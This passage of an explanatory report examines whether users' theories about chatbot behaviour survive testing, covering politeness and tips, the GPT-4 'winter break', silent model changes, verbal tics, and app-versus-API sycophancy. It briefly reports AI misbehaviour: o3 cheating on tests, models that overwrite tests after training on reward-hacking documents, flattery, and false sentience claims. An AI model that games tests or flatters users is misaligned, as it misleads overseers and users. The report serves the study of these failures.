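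The academics also found that a published score can go out of date within weeks. In Paech's August data, the API version of the GPT-5 chat model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, the same prompts and the same model name gave roughly the opposite result. One person with a leaderboard can rerun a test like this quickly. Testing in the app with human graders is more realistic but takes far longer, and Kirgis and colleagues could test only two models that way.

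### Is knowing a model well a kind of evidence?

People who have spent hundreds of hours with a model often say they know how it tends to behave. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI was surprised and asked why. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the replies in *AI Craziness Notes*. Paech answered that Sonnet "goes hard on woo narratives". Near called Sonnet's shape "loopy and spiraly" and said it could get excited about many subjects and keep reinforcing them, while GPT-4o got less excited.

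There are good reasons to listen to practitioners. Near's description, unlike the score, suggests which conversations to examine and that the model's own enthusiasm makes them worse. Practitioners also compare many models and can notice a behavior before anybody has a name or a test for it. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, sensed that something was off about the flattering GPT-4o update.

But Near explained the score after seeing it, and most people can find a reason for a result they already know. Hua's test also shows that such knowledge can be right but too broad. Sonnet may well have gotten carried away on some subjects, but it didn't reinforce the delusions of everyone who had them.

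Familiarity with a model has other weaknesses that more practice may not fix. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message mostly determines how far a model drifts. If so, a person who always writes in a mystical style gets to know a mystical version of the model, while an accountant gets to know a different one, and each could describe that version confidently and accurately. People also become attached to particular models. Lopez found that the spiral communities widely complained that GPT-5 was less "emergent", which probably reflects what they missed in GPT-4o as much as GPT-5 itself.

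Users' claims to know a model well are fairly easy to test. A tester could show an experienced user 20 pairs of replies, each with one from the old version of a model and one from the new, and ask which is which. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. A score that high would show that the user can detect a real difference, but not that they understand its cause. Testing their explanations would require them to write down predictions for new prompts before anyone runs those prompts.

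Until somebody has passed such a test, their impression is a good reason to run an experiment and helps in deciding what to vary in it. But it is weak evidence about how often a behavior happens, because even a very experienced user has mostly seen their own conversations.

### Who gets the credit

The practitioners whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were careful about credit. One insisted that most of the examples in a popular blog post came from other people and that the post only collected and analyzed them. Lopez also added a note to her post saying that a Reddit user, /u/LynkedUp, had documented the general pattern before her. Giving credit helps readers avoid counting one sighting several times, which they may do if ten accounts post the same strange reply without saying where they got it.

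Formal studies have credited their sources fairly well in these cases. Land and Bartolo cite the original glitch-token posts and a blog post by Martin Fell, and put the famous token in their title. Kirgis and colleagues made Paech a co-author. He knew the test thoroughly, but his involvement means the study is not a fully independent check on his work. Yee and colleagues say plainly that their research questions came from Twitter's users, but identify many of the tweets only by number.

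Developers have used publicly posted examples to fix vulnerabilities in their models, without always paying the people who found them. One member of a professional red team told Inie and colleagues that the team had first tried an academic framework, then went back and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Another interviewee, who was doing the same thing for free, hoped somebody would offer them a job. Shen and colleagues proposed paying users who report biases, as software companies pay people who report security flaws. Twitter announced such a program while their paper was under review.

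## Do users' theories about model behavior survive testing?

People who notice something odd in a chatbot usually have an explanation for it. An explanation that spreads among users before anyone has tested it is a folk hypothesis. This report has already discussed two. Older conversations refuted the theory that a blog post started ChatGPT's goblin habit, and the Waluigi account of Bing's hostility has only weak support. Four others have spread much more widely. Users claim that models give better answers for tips or kind words, that GPT-4 slowed down for the holidays, that companies secretly make their models worse, and that each model has its own verbal tics.

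### Tips, threats and good manners

The idea that ChatGPT works harder for a tip comes from a test that a programmer known as thebes posted on X, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*. CIO Dive reports that promising a tip led to longer responses, but the extra length may just be padding. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reports that a study of 26 prompting tactics credited tips with improvements of up to 45 percent. A blogger who tried tips and threats found that some seemed to have an effect but saw no clear pattern, according to Best of AI's *Does Offering ChatGPT a Tip Cause it to Generate Better Text?* (2024).

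Researchers have tested emotional appeals and politeness more thoroughly. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 phrases based on psychological theories, such as "This is very important to my career", by adding them to the prompts for 45 tasks on six models. The paper reported relative improvements of 8 percent on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115 percent on the BIG-Bench tasks.

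Both figures depend on choosing the best phrase after seeing the results. These are the Instruction Induction scores for prompts that people had written and that contained no worked examples:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.75 | 51.65 |
| With a phrase, average of all 11 | 78.96 | 51.98 |
| With the best phrase | 81.60 | 55.24 |

The average phrase raised the six-model score by a third of a point. Three models gained points and three lost them, including GPT-4, which got slightly worse. The best phrase did much better, but the best of 11 would look good even if none of them worked. If the scores of 11 useless phrases vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 1.6 standard deviations, or 3.2 points, above their average. The actual gap between the best phrase and the average was 3.26 points.

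The 115 percent gain is even less impressive. It averages a 17 percent gain with prompts written by people and a 213 percent gain with prompts written by a program. The best phrases raised the score of the program's prompts from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 100 represents a human expert.

Some of the phrases also did more than appeal to emotion. The most effective one on BIG-Bench asked the model for a confidence score and a brief explanation of its main reasons, then mentioned the user's career. A request for reasons could improve an answer by itself. In a separate test, 106 people rated GPT-4's replies to 30 questions. Replies to emotional prompts scored 10.9 percent higher on average, but the raters saw only one reply to each version of a question.

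In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, which began with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They asked each question 100 times to avoid relying on single replies, then counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90 percent of the time, or more than half the time.

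For GPT-4o, none of the three counts differed reliably between the polite and the commanding version. For GPT-4o mini, one of them did, in favor of "Please". But the wording had large effects on some questions. On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and on another it was right 63 points more often with the other wording. These effects canceled out across the whole set, and nobody knows why the wording affected particular questions as it did.

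A user who got a better answer after adding "please" may have seen a real effect, but would be wrong to expect the same effect on the next question.

Small tests of politeness can make these swings look like a rule. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones and found that it got 84.8 percent right when they were very rude and 80.8 percent when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, reused the rude and polite phrases on 1,446 questions and three other models, with ten runs per question. They found significant effects only in some humanities subjects and only with the GPT and Llama models, and in those cases rudeness made answers worse. The effects mostly disappeared when they pooled the subjects.

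Repeated runs also show that a difference of a few points can mean little, because a model's score varies even when the prompts stay the same. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times for each of several prompt tones. Its average scores for polite, very polite and sycophantic prompts were all between 88.5 and 88.7 percent, but its ten runs with the very polite prompts ranged from 87.7 to 89.8 percent.

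Politeness may affect other qualities of a response more than its correctness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Rohit Kumar (2026) scored 22,500 prompts and responses on eight factors, including clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11 percent, but not in every language or with every model.

The swings on single questions might still be exploitable. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Fixed emotions made little difference, and "I am extremely angry" had only slightly more effect than "I am angry". They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question and tested it on different questions. This improved accuracy more reliably than the fixed emotions did on average. Li and colleagues had also picked the phrase to suit the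 task, but they picked it using the same results they reported, so those results can't show whether the choice was more than luck.

### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave simplified answers, refused some tasks, or explained how to do the work instead of doing it. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said the change was unintentional and that it had not updated the model since November 11. Some users suspected that the model had learned from human writing that people do less in December. ChatGPT's hidden instructions gave the model the date.

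On December 11, Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, posted a test of this idea. He used the API to give GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task repeatedly, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. The 477 replies for May averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. According to a t-test, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in four million (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

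This was a much better test than most folk hypotheses get. Lynch knew in advance which month should produce shorter replies, changed only the date, and collected plenty of samples. But the December replies were only 5 percent shorter, and writing a slightly shorter program is different from refusing to write one. His p-value implies a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a randomly chosen May reply would be longer than a randomly chosen December reply only about 59 percent of the time.

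Some users who repeated the test could not reproduce the difference, according to CIO Dive, but TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that someone did. Both reports could be right, because a small replication would often miss an effect of this size. A replication with 80 replies for each month would find a statistically significant difference only a little more than half the time.

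Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small enough to "well just be due to chance". Random variation between replies does not plausibly explain Lynch's numbers, unless his replies were not independent. But his test could not rule out another kind of chance, because he compared only two months. If any change of date affects a model's replies a little, two months will usually differ whether or not one of them contains Christmas.

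Later research suggests that dates do work this way. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open-weight models the same test questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. They set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so repeating a prompt with the same date gave the same reply. Between two dates, a median of 6.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only about 2 points because most of these changes canceled out, much as they did for "Please" and "I order".

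*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024 and found no consistent trend over the year in multiple-choice scores. If models had learned to slack off in December, one would expect several of them to get worse at the same time of year. But a date that raised one model's score raised another's about half the time, as would happen by chance. Switching among six wordings of the system prompt changed one Llama model's score about as much as changing the date did. Models seem to be sensitive to the system prompt in general, including the date, which changes every day.

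These experiments measured correct answers rather than effort, and neither included GPT-4 Turbo. They also don't rule out that a particular model reacts to a particular month. January dates changed the output of one small Llama model five times as much as its median date did, while for two other models the year mattered more. So Lynch may have found a real difference between May and December in GPT-4 Turbo, but he lacked evidence that it was related to holidays.

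A simpler explanation for the original complaints is that the new version may have been lazier. OpenAI's last update came in November, shortly before people began complaining, and the company said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities. Giving the November version a May date could test this explanation against the seasonal one. The laziness should disappear if the date caused it and remain if the update did. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman said in February 2024 that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, but an improvement by then would fit both explanations, because a seasonal slump would also have ended.

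### Has the company secretly made the model worse?

Zaharia had already been involved in an argument about a more persistent complaint, that models were getting worse over time. In July 2023, he, Lingjiao Chen and James Zou reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become significantly worse at some tasks over a few months. In one of their most widely quoted results, GPT-4 had become far worse at telling whether a number was prime.

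Critics objected that all the numbers in this test were prime. Suppose a model always answers "prime" and, after an update, always answers "not prime." Its score on this test would fall from 100 percent to zero, although neither version can recognize a prime. If half the numbers were not prime, both versions would score 50 percent. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had therefore shown that the model's behavior changed, but their test could not show that it had lost an ability.

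Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that nobody could build dependable software on a model that kept changing without release notes. Both points apply to many later complaints, because users get harder to impress and usually have no record of what the model was like before.

Users are sometimes right. In August and early September 2025, many complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. Anthropic confirmed this in a post-mortem on September 17 and attributed it to three separate infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The bugs affected the systems that ran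 the models, which had not been retrained.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing bug affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of the post-mortem, reports that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault can reach that many people while affecting few requests. If it occurs in 1 percent of messages at random, someone who sends 36 messages has a 30 percent chance of encountering it at least once.

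These numbers help explain why the complaints were hard to interpret. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two people using the same model on the same afternoon could get different results, and one would complain while the other said everything was fine. According to InfoQ, the reports initially looked like normal variation, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. On September 12, Anthropic wrote in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

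Users in such cases often suspect that the company has weakened the model on purpose to save money. Anthropic denied this, writing in a statement quoted by Willison that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The users were right that something was wrong. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's denial directly, but the bugs are enough to explain the symptoms, and a deliberate reduction in quality would not obviously explain the odd characters in the text.

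Developers still change models without renaming them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service on September 25, 2026, three days after launch, to reduce repeated tool calls (requests by the model to run another program). Xiaomi disclosed the change two days later. Anyone comparing the service before and after the change without knowing about it would have been comparing two models. In May 2026, a Reddit user claimed that Google had silently quantized Gemini 3.1, meaning that it had stored the model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The review leaves out this claim because it could not be verified.

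A change in the date can also mislead users. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day changed whether the answer was correct on a median of 4.3 percent of questions. Suppose a user saves 200 questions and runs them again the next day. About nine results will change, perhaps four for the better and five for the worse. If the user posts only the five new failures, the model will seem to have declined overnight. Researchers can be misled too, because none of the 11 widely used evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

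### Do models have verbal tics?

Users also say they can recognize a model by its habits, such as praising every question, setting up needless contrasts or overusing words like "delve". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation requires, so a word is not a tic just because it is common. For example, a chatbot has a good reason to mention side effects often when people ask about medicines.

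The best evidence comes from scientific writing. Juzek and Ward compared abstracts written by people with ones generated by GPT-3.5, and identified 21 words that the model favored and that had become more common in published abstracts. Kobak and colleagues looked for unexpected increases in the use of particular words across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of those published in 2024. Both results concern large collections of text. They don't show that a model wrote a particular abstract because it contains "delve", since people use that word too.

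There is much less evidence about the models people use now. The review includes 28 public discussions and personal reviews, and their writers disagree. For example, one Hacker News user found GPT-6 Astra's prose dense and tiring, while a YouTube reviewer praised it but still noticed an "AI smell". A Chinese reviewer found that the same model repeated itself in one writing task and wrote precisely in another, but had given it extra writing instructions only for the second. Nobody can calculate a rate from these reports because the writers don't say how many replies they had read.

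The review's authors propose two measures that would give a rate. For a phrase such as "great question", they are:

I = (replies that contain the phrase) / (all replies)

U = (replies in which at least one use is unnecessary) / (all replies)

If 30 of 100 replies contain the phrase and human judges consider it unnecessary in 24 of them, then I is 0.30 and U is 0.24. A program can calculate I, but U requires people who understand the context. Both matter because, as the author of one Chinese post in the review pointed out, ordinary human writing also contains the kind of contrast that people treat as a sign of AI. The author recommended judging whole passages.

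Both figures need a baseline. The paper suggests giving each model the same tasks and comparing the results with human writing for a similar purpose and audience, since an encyclopedia article and a support chat follow different conventions. It also recommends reporting the length of replies. Suppose two models use a phrase once per 1,000 words, but one writes 200-word replies and the other writes 600-word replies. If the uses are spread at random, the phrase will appear in about 18 percent of the short replies and 45 percent of the long ones. The second model will seem to have a tic only because its replies are longer.

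Another proposal is to look for possible tics in one sample and measure them in another, because among thousands of phrases, some will be unusually common in any sample by chance. Sam Paech, who built Spiral-Bench, has also published a "Slop Score" with explicit weights for overused words, contrasts and three-word sequences. Others can criticize a measure this specific, but it covers creative writing and essays and may not suit ordinary chats.

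There is good evidence that models have characteristic habits of language, at least for the older models that researchers have studied, but most claims about a particular tic in a current model remain untested. Users' explanations for the tics have even less support. Some users blamed the odd wording of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on distillation (training on another model's outputs), and the Hacker News user suggested that GPT-6 Astra was trying to save tokens. Counting phrases could show that the habits exist but could not confirm either explanation.

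### What a fair test needs

These cases failed for different reasons, and a large sample would not have fixed all of them. Lynch collected plenty of replies but compared too few months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the wrong kind of numbers. The Claude users observed correctly, but they couldn't find the cause without access to the servers.

The tester should write down the prediction before collecting results, including what would count as failure. Otherwise almost any outcome can seem to support the theory. Someone who believes that tips improve replies could interpret longer replies as more effort and shorter ones as getting to the point. The prediction also has to differ from what rival explanations predict. Shorter replies in December would fit the holiday theory, but also the theory that every change of date has some effect.

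Testing many phrases creates a separate problem. By convention, researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose someone tests 20 phrases that do nothing at all. The expected number of false successes is

20 × 0.05 = 1

If someone tests 20 phrases that have no effect, each at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Someone who posts only the phrase that appeared to work would be reporting a chance result without knowing it. Li and colleagues used 11 phrases, 45 tasks and six models, which makes 2,970 combinations. Even if no phrase had any effect, testing each combination separately at the 5 percent level would produce about 150 false successes.

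The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 phrases, each would need a result below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which lowers the chance of any false success to about 5 percent. Real effects can still pass this stricter threshold. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order" on 198 questions and listed the 20 with the largest differences, without correcting for the number of comparisons. With the correction, 17 of the 20 would still be significant. Lynch's result would also pass easily, but the correction protects only against luck, so passing it would not explain why the two months differed.

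For that, he needed a matched control, such as other pairs of months. The control for a set of primes is similar numbers that are not prime. For a model's prose, it is human writing of the same kind. For an emotional appeal, it could be a neutral sentence of about the same length, which would show whether the emotion matters or whether any extra sentence would have the same effect.

The tester also has to record exactly which model answered. The product name is not enough, as Xiaomi's replacement showed. The verbal tics review recommends recording the exact model identifier, the time, the app or API, the system instructions, the earlier conversation and the settings. Zahran and colleagues would add the date that the model receives. App users cannot see all of this, but they can at least save the full conversation and note when it took place. Someone who wants to know next year whether a model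 has gotten worse should save a set of questions now, with many replies to each.

A fair test of the winter break theory would not be difficult. The tester would choose a fixed version of each of several models and a few dozen programming tasks, and predict that December dates produce the least complete programs. Each model would do every task many times under dates from all 12 months, and judges who could not see the dates would score the programs. If dates only add noise, December will come last in any one model about one time in 12, so that result in a single model would be weak evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the effects of dates on different models were essentially unrelated, so the chance of December coming last by accident is about one in 144 for both of two models and about one in 1,728 for all of three.

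## Can researchers reproduce what users saw?

Researchers could run a fair test of the winter break theory on today's models, but not on the model that started the complaints. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models leaving its API, gives October 23, 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for the last versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Anyone who wants to check what users saw in 2023 has to use a different model and argue that it is similar enough.

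### The model may be gone

Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns within ten days of its launch, so nobody could repeat a conversation as long as Roose's. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update after a few days.

Other versions of GPT-4o lasted longer. Nathan Lambert recounts in *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. On February 17, OpenAI also closed the API version meant to match the one in ChatGPT. Researchers could still study some date-stamped versions of GPT-4o through the API, but not the version closest to what people had been using.

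Models tested in published research can also become unavailable. OpenAI has shut down both API versions that Kirgis and colleagues used to study delusional conversations. It plans to remove o3, which METR caught cheating on its tests, on December 11, 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before removing its main models and three months' notice for chat versions, but it may remove a preview model with only two weeks' notice.

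### The app and the API give different answers

Even while a model is available, researchers may not be testing what the public uses. An app like ChatGPT has a system prompt and memory, and may also have safety filters and a router that sends some messages to a different model. The API normally leaves these out. Yet a 2026 review by Peters and Piedrahita found that 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through APIs. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026), the source for that figure, compares app and API access directly.

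Researchers used the Reddit conflicts from *ELEPHANT*, sending each of four models 1,000 posts whose writers were in the wrong and 1,000 conflicts told from both sides. They sent each prompt through the API once at the default settings and, except for ChatGPT, once more with the randomness setting at zero. A program also entered each prompt into the app three times, always in a new conversation. They collected 57,000 responses in total. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses, first through the API at default settings and then in the app.

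| Measure | ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 96.2 → 96.4 | 81.5 → 92.7 | 74.4 → 89.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| Indirectness | 74.8 → 92.3 | 33.1 → 64.3 | 39.4 → 60.6 | 40.3 → 45.9 |
| Framing | 62.8 → 92.7 | 44.9 → 59.9 | 63.4 → 58.9 | 62.0 → 63.1 |
| Clears both sides | 20.4 → 44.6 | 22.1 → 38.3 | 11.1 → 20.9 | 82.3 → 43.0 |

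Klem and Peters report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For ChatGPT's acceptance of the user's framing, the odds are 0.927 / 0.073 ≈ 12.7 in the app and 0.628 / 0.372 ≈ 1.7 through the API. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives 7.56 (95 percent confidence interval 6.22 to 9.20), the highest ratio in the study. ChatGPT accepted the framing about 1.5 times as often in the app as through the API, not seven times as often.

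DeepSeek had the largest difference in percentage points, but in the opposite direction. It cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API but only 43 percent in the app. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China, where DeepSeek is based. That seems unlikely to me, because the same company built both the app and the API. A different system prompt or a different version of the model would explain the gap more simply, but outsiders can't check either explanation.

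The conclusions hardly changed when the researchers set the randomness to zero or analyzed each of the three app runs separately. The labels are a bigger problem. GPT-4o labeled the responses for the first three measures, and when two people labeled 100 of them, it matched the labels they agreed on only 64 to 73 percent of the time. It labeled 52 percent of responses as accepting the user's framing, while the people labeled 30 percent that way. The rates in the table may therefore be too high, although the gaps are somewhat more reliable because GPT-4o labeled both sets. The last row, which includes the DeepSeek reversal and a large gap for ChatGPT, didn't require labeling because the models answered only with a verdict.

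OpenAI also replaced the default model in ChatGPT on May 5, 2026, between the two halves of the data collection, so the researchers had to make their program select GPT-5.3 explicitly. If they had missed the change, they would have compared two different models and attributed the result to the app.

### No fixed correction

Apps don't always make models more sycophantic, so researchers can't simply adjust their API results upward. Kirgis and colleagues measured open praise from OpenAI's models in 20-turn conversations about delusions and conspiracies, rather than in single replies about quarrels. Their graders gave GPT-4o an average sycophancy score of 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in the app, while GPT-5 scored 0.77 and 0.78. GPT-4o also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app, so in these conversations the app may have been safer than the model that researchers normally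 test.

The app can also change while the API stays the same. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. Less than two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75, with no documented version change. Through the API, the average rating was 24.8 both times. Between the two tests, Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, and that update is a plausible cause. Someone testing only the API would have missed the change.

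Scarso and colleagues also stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, because models' scores through it differed by up to 10 points from their scores through the companies' own APIs. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter for their API tests, so it could account for some of the gap they found between app and API, though nobody has tested that.

An obvious remedy is to add the app's instructions to the API request. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried this in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, as part of a comparison of seven chatbot systems on nine benchmarks. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On 100 of *ELEPHANT*'s two-sided conflicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 cleared both sides 28.4 points more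 often in the app.

The researchers then added publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests for five of the systems. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings didn't help either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't reveal whether the app and the API run exactly the same model. Wang and colleagues therefore can't say what causes the gap, but they found that the controls available to outsiders don't remove it.

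These results show that many claims about the public's exposure to sycophancy are too strong. A rate measured through the API applies only to that API setup. For the three American chatbots that Klem and Peters tested, it would mostly understate how often app users encounter sycophantic replies, while for DeepSeek's moral verdicts it would be almost twice the app's rate. An estimate for the public would have to weight each app's rate by how much people use the app, use questions that people really ask, and include the effects of memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and Wang and colleagues switched memory off, so neither study tested memory, which OpenAI suspected of sometimes worsening GPT-4o's flattery.

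### What outsiders never receive

Outsiders can't test OpenAI's explanations for the flattery and the goblins because they can't see the company's reward signals or training data. Lambert describes character training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

Transcripts that users share also leave out a lot. A screenshot rarely shows the exact model version, whether the user was on an app or an API, or whether the prompt was part of a continuing conversation. The reporting checklist that *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) follows asks for all three.

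Full logs are better because researchers can read what happened without simulating a user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studies the original conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages, and such claims were much more common in longer conversations. But researchers can't tell from these logs how common such conversations are, or whether the claims prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length.

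### What substitutes can prove

Open-weight models remain available because anyone can keep a copy, so researchers can repeat an experiment years later. They can also alter the models' internal activity, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. Such an experiment can show that a mechanism produces the behavior in that model, but not that the same mechanism was at work in Bing. A failure to reproduce the behavior would also be weak evidence about Bing.

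Researchers can also train a model to show the behavior. As with Meta's experiment on heart emojis, this can show that a kind of training is enough to produce a behavior, but not that it did so in the original model. In *Open Character Training*, Lambert and his colleagues trained open models to have personas such as sarcastic or poetic, then prompted them to break character. Personas that came only from a system prompt broke easily, while trained ones persisted. How easily a strange behavior stops might therefore be a clue to its origin, but a weak one, since OpenAI used an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins that training had apparently produced.

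Researchers can also use cheap, repeated tests to record how a model behaves before anyone complains. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sends identical prompts to models from many companies and can repeat them with every release. The tests that run through an API cost a median of three cents per model.

In one study, 45 models answered questions about 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to a suggestion made some models up to 32 points more likely to agree and others up to 32 points less likely. Newer models tended to resist, but adding "maybe?" made all 45 models agree more often, by 19.6 points on average. Someone who had tested only "right?" might have concluded that newer models no longer go along with users.

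Such a record can prove that a model's answers to particular prompts changed between two dates, which users can't do from memory. It can't explain the change, and it would probably have missed the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT but not in the API. Parikh also warns that public test prompts can enter training data, so researchers need to use fresh prompts alongside the fixed ones.

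### When a repeat may be imitation

Published transcripts can enter training data too. If a new model threatens a user and calls itself Sydney, it may have the same weakness as Bing, or it may be imitating transcripts from its training data. The original behavior can't have begun as an imitation of the famous transcripts, because Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney in November 2022, before they existed. But imitation is possible in later experiments. The three models in *The Assistant Axis* came out well after the Bing stories, so some of their drift could reflect what people wrote about Sydney.

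Experiments suggest that training a model on descriptions of misbehavior can be enough to encourage it. In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of reward hacking but contained no examples of it. After brief further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the models were more sycophantic and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Training like that used for commercial models removed the worst behavior, but slight effects remained.

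Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026 after training models from scratch. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

Neither experiment shows that the Bing transcripts changed any commercial model. To test whether they could, researchers could train a model twice, once with the transcripts and discussions of them and once without, and run the same conversations with both versions. They would need control of the training data, which outside researchers have only for fairly small models.

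### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It listed lost research among the downsides of retiring models, but did not promise access to them, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment as more than he had seen from other laboratories and noted that practical access to old models was still missing.

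Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic intends to grant those requests liberally but has not promised similar access to other retired models.

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces free access for 100,000 researchers. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the access will last through 2027. The offer covers current frontier models, so it doesn't help researchers investigate withdrawn models.

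Some of GPT-4o's admirers want OpenAI to publish its weights as an archive. Under one proposal from October 2026, OpenAI would release only the finished model, without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Access to the weights would let researchers examine the model's internal activity and repeat experiments indefinitely. To study the flattery of April 2025, however, they would need the weights of the update that produced it, along with the system prompt and memory features ChatGPT used at the time.

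## What is lost when discovery waits for public release?

Researchers would depend less on withdrawn models if more of these behaviors were found before release. But developers have a serious argument for releasing a model to learn about it, because some behaviors hardly ever appear until a great many people use it.

A week after Bing Chat's launch, Microsoft wrote that it had to build the product in the open and that "this can't be done solely in the lab". People in more than 169 countries were testing the preview, and some used the chat for "social entertainment", a use the company had not fully foreseen. In May, Microsoft (2023) called this real-world testing "critical to our success". OpenAI calls its general policy iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release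 gives society time to adapt. The company had been more cautious with GPT-2, an early model that it initially held back for fear of malicious use.

### How many conversations does it take?

Suppose a behavior occurs in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 5,000 independent test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A developer would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. In 100 million conversations with the public, the behavior will appear about 1,000 times.

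A behavior can also be absent from a test and still occur many times after release. If 5,000 test conversations contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700 (at 95 percent confidence), or about 60,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

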